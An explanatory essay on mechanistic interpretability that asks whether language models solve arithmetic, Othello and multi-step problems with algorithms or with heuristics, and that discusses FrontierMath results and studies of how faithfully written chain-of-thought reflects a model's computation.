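The step from board to legal moves in Othello-GPT has a short description, because a few lines of code could print all the board patterns from the rules of the game. There is no known short description of how the network groups those patterns, since many neurons respond to several patterns at once. The step from the list of moves to the board looks less orderly. The A4 rule covers a single line of squares, and it's unclear whether the network has a matching rule for every similar line.

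In the small network that runs the Clock algorithm, one formula describes most of the neurons. For GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has the same form for every neuron, but it has 27 adjustable numbers for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 in total. A table of the answers to all 10,000 sums they tested would be much shorter. Their four-stage summary is brief, but it doesn't explain how the model combines the two numbers.

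No known rule generates the ranges of the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B, such as 150 to 180 and 240 to 270. This is only weak evidence against an algorithm, because a short description may exist that no one has found.

A researcher may also be able to summarize the rules with a short formula that the network doesn't use. Training adjusts the network's weights without using the formula, so a network could learn a rule for one part of the board and miss the same rule elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by testing the network on inputs that were missing from training.

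### Results beyond the training data

Even an exact adder fails on numbers too long for it, so a fair test uses inputs that are short enough for the network but were not in its training data. Othello-GPT passed such a test on games with an opening left out of its training data, and the modular-addition network passed one on sums left out of its training data. The test is hard to run on Llama3-8B because outsiders don't know which sums its training text contained.

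Models with similar accuracy within the training range can perform very differently outside it. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares models that are given extra computation in different ways, all trained on problems of depth 3 to 6. In this range, two models that reason in hidden states instead of words were nearly perfect, and one that writes out its reasoning was also highly accurate. At depths 7 to 12, the two hidden-state models did best and the one with written reasoning did worst.

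### The pattern of errors

A bag of heuristics should fail on inputs that its rules cover badly, while an algorithm that runs imperfectly should fail more often when a problem takes more steps. Shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, can help distinguish these explanations. Memorised rules should work best for a shift of 13, which is by far the most common on the internet, but a method that moves one letter at a time should work best for a shift of 1, which takes only one step.

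Prabhakar and colleagues found both effects in GPT-4. It did unusually well on the common shift of 13, and it also did better on small shifts than on most large ones. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the success of written reasoning depends on the probability of the output, memorisation and the complexity of the steps. A short rule applied repeatedly to its own result is an algorithm, even if it's an unreliable one. So if the second effect comes from heuristics that each move a letter one place, and that the model can chain only a few times, the model is still using an algorithm.

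Pan and colleagues also describe a clear case of errors that match a gap in a model's rules. In a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues (not the Othello researchers), models did arithmetic over several statements without writing down the steps. They often treated operations as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, which is true of 7 + 3 but not of 7 − 3. This worked while the statements followed a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled them.

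Llama3-8B's errors in arithmetic fit this pattern less well, since Nikankin and colleagues counted more matching heuristics on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Reused results

In a strict bag of heuristics, no rule depends on the result of another. The adder is not a strict bag, because three carries depend on $g_0$. The legal-move step in Othello-GPT is not one either, because its detectors all use the same representation of the board. This shared representation, the short description and the results on unseen games make "algorithm" a better name for that step than "bag of heuristics", even though separate neurons handle separate squares.

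Two-step questions show reuse even more directly. Replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Sacramento". Biran and colleagues, whose work Pan and colleagues review, found that many failures on such questions occur because a model works out the intermediate answer too late, when too few layers remain to use it. Copying the late state back into an earlier layer and rerunning the layers after it corrected some of these errors. This would not help if the model had only looked up a direct association between the question and the final answer.

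Such associations are also common. In work that Pan and colleagues cite, Yang and colleagues found that models represented the intermediate answer when they reasoned in two steps but not when they took a shortcut. Performance fell by almost a factor of three when the researchers excluded the shortcuts.

One network can contain both an algorithm and a heuristic. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find a path through a tree. According to Pan and colleagues, it starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. When this doesn't reach the start, a heuristic that looks one step ahead helps complete the path. The evidence on reuse is incomplete for Llama's arithmetic neurons because it's still unclear what supplies the difference that neurons like 12439 respond to.

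### Features as by-products

Interpretability researchers usually picture a network as representing features, which circuits then compute with. Lewis Smith, quoted in *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, suggests that the circuits may come first instead, and that features may sometimes be a residue of what the circuits do. Smith also worries about cataloguing features without asking what they are for.

A catalogue of the adder's gates could list the one for $p_1$ AND $g_0$ as "one number leaves remainder 1 and the other remainder 3", and this would be correct for all 64 pairs. But readers couldn't learn from this entry that the gate handles a carry. They would have to follow its output to the next gates. Similarly, the labels that Nikankin and colleagues gave to 91% of the top neurons could all be accurate and still not reveal how the model subtracts.

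A computation may also have no feature for what researchers most want to know. A chess program that searches thousands of positions stores the move it picks, but the reason for picking it may lie in the whole search and not be stored anywhere. Features are still useful, as the swap of the Texas features in Haiku shows.

### What simple arithmetic predicts about mathematics

Nikankin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that improving models' mathematics may require changes to training or architecture. They suspected that models learn heuristics early and then keep reinforcing them, and they left open whether regularisation (training that discourages overfitting) could prevent this. Pan and colleagues report that in small networks, smaller initial weights and a stronger penalty on large weights push training towards compact, rule-like solutions, which gives some support to the idea that changes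 to training matter.

Language models have since become far better at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems by professional mathematicians, which can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These last two scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they are for a revised set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

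These numbers need some caution because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 test problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55% against 25%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant and we can't infer anything about Astra from it. AI systems have made much less progress on problems that mathematicians haven't solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 open problems and $300 of computing for each, and Astra solved 3%, or about two.

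Still, a model that solves most of Tier 4 does far more than a study of "226 - 68 =" would suggest, mainly because such studies look at a single forward pass. Models that write out their reasoning use a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. A model that wrote down the board after each move could replay a whole game of Othello, which Othello-GPT has too few layers to do in one pass. The models on Tier 4 can also run Python, so they don't need to do the arithmetic themselves.

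Pan and colleagues summarise the theory behind this. In one pass, a standard transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers can handle. With enough written steps, it can solve any problem in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input. Computer scientists believe that P is much larger, though nobody has proved it. (Pan and colleagues give parity, i.e. whether a count is odd, as a problem out of reach for one pass, but it lies within TC⁰.)

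Column addition shows how heuristics within a pass can add up to an algorithm across passes. For 4,786 + 2,547, a model can write:

1. 6 + 7 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
2. 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
3. 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
4. 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 7,333.

Each line needs only two digits and a carry, so there are 200 cases. The model could handle all of them with memorised rules and still add numbers of almost any length, provided it keeps track of its place. But if each step is right 99% of the time and the model doesn't check its work, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90%.

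The progress on Tier 4 therefore doesn't refute Nikankin and colleagues. Developers did change the training, notably by using reinforcement learning to improve written reasoning, which is the kind of change those researchers had in mind. But the scores don't confirm their diagnosis either, because they don't show how Astra would subtract 68 from 226 in one pass. The broad hypothesis is even harder to test with scores, because it sets no limit on what combined heuristics can do, so a score of 10% would have fit it equally well.

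The computation in a single pass may become more important again. OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, which means more of the work happens inside the network.

### Shortcuts in written reasoning

A model may not use the steps it writes to reach its answer, even when they look like an algorithm. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues on hard competition problems, including some from the Putnam exam for undergraduates. Models sometimes made a nonsensical leap in the written solution and still gave the correct answer, so at least part of the answer must have come from something other than the written steps. In another study that Pan and colleagues review, Dutta and colleagues found that a model tried to answer directly from the question while also working through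 the steps, and that the two routes met in later layers.

Extra text can help even when it is meaningless. Pfau and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, and models could still solve some complex problems. The dots give the model more room to compute in parallel, which suits a bag of heuristics at least as well as a step-by-step method. Pan and colleagues take this finding as evidence that the additional tokens provide depth, which seems doubtful because a dot can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

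*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests how much models depend on their written steps. It removes one step at a time to see whether the answer changes (necessity), and it also presents single steps alone to see whether the answer survives (sufficiency). The combined score is

$$\text{necessity}\times(1-\text{sufficiency}).$$

General-purpose models scored at most 0.03 on sentiment and school mathematics, while models trained with reinforcement learning to reason scored above 0.2. On five of six tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 74% to 88% of its steps, and a single step was enough in at most 2% of cases. On medical questions, it needed only 24%.

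A low score doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, though. If two sentences both state that 12 apples are left, removing either one won't change the answer, even though the answer depends on that number. Ablating redundant neurons one at a time has the same problem. A high score shows that the model uses its steps, but the steps can still be wrong. One model that depended on its steps answered just 43% of the questions correctly.

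The type of problem also seems to matter. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models follow precise steps on well-structured tasks and fall back on pattern recognition when the next step is ambiguous. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a similar argument about everyday questions of cause and effect, and extends it to people. The details usually matter in such questions, so matching a case to familiar ones may work better than applying an abstract model. But the study could not inspect the language models' internal mechanisms, so it can't rule out that they also use abstract models.

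Whether a model's written steps form a general method may depend on how it learned to write them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer trained on problems with at most four steps, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. It then solved problems with up to 11 steps. The theory behind the experiment requires that the training data include enough simple examples. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, by contrast, written reasoning did worst on problems deeper than those in training. The two studies use different tasks and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the difference, but they show that writing out the steps doesn't guarantee an algorithm that works beyond the training range.
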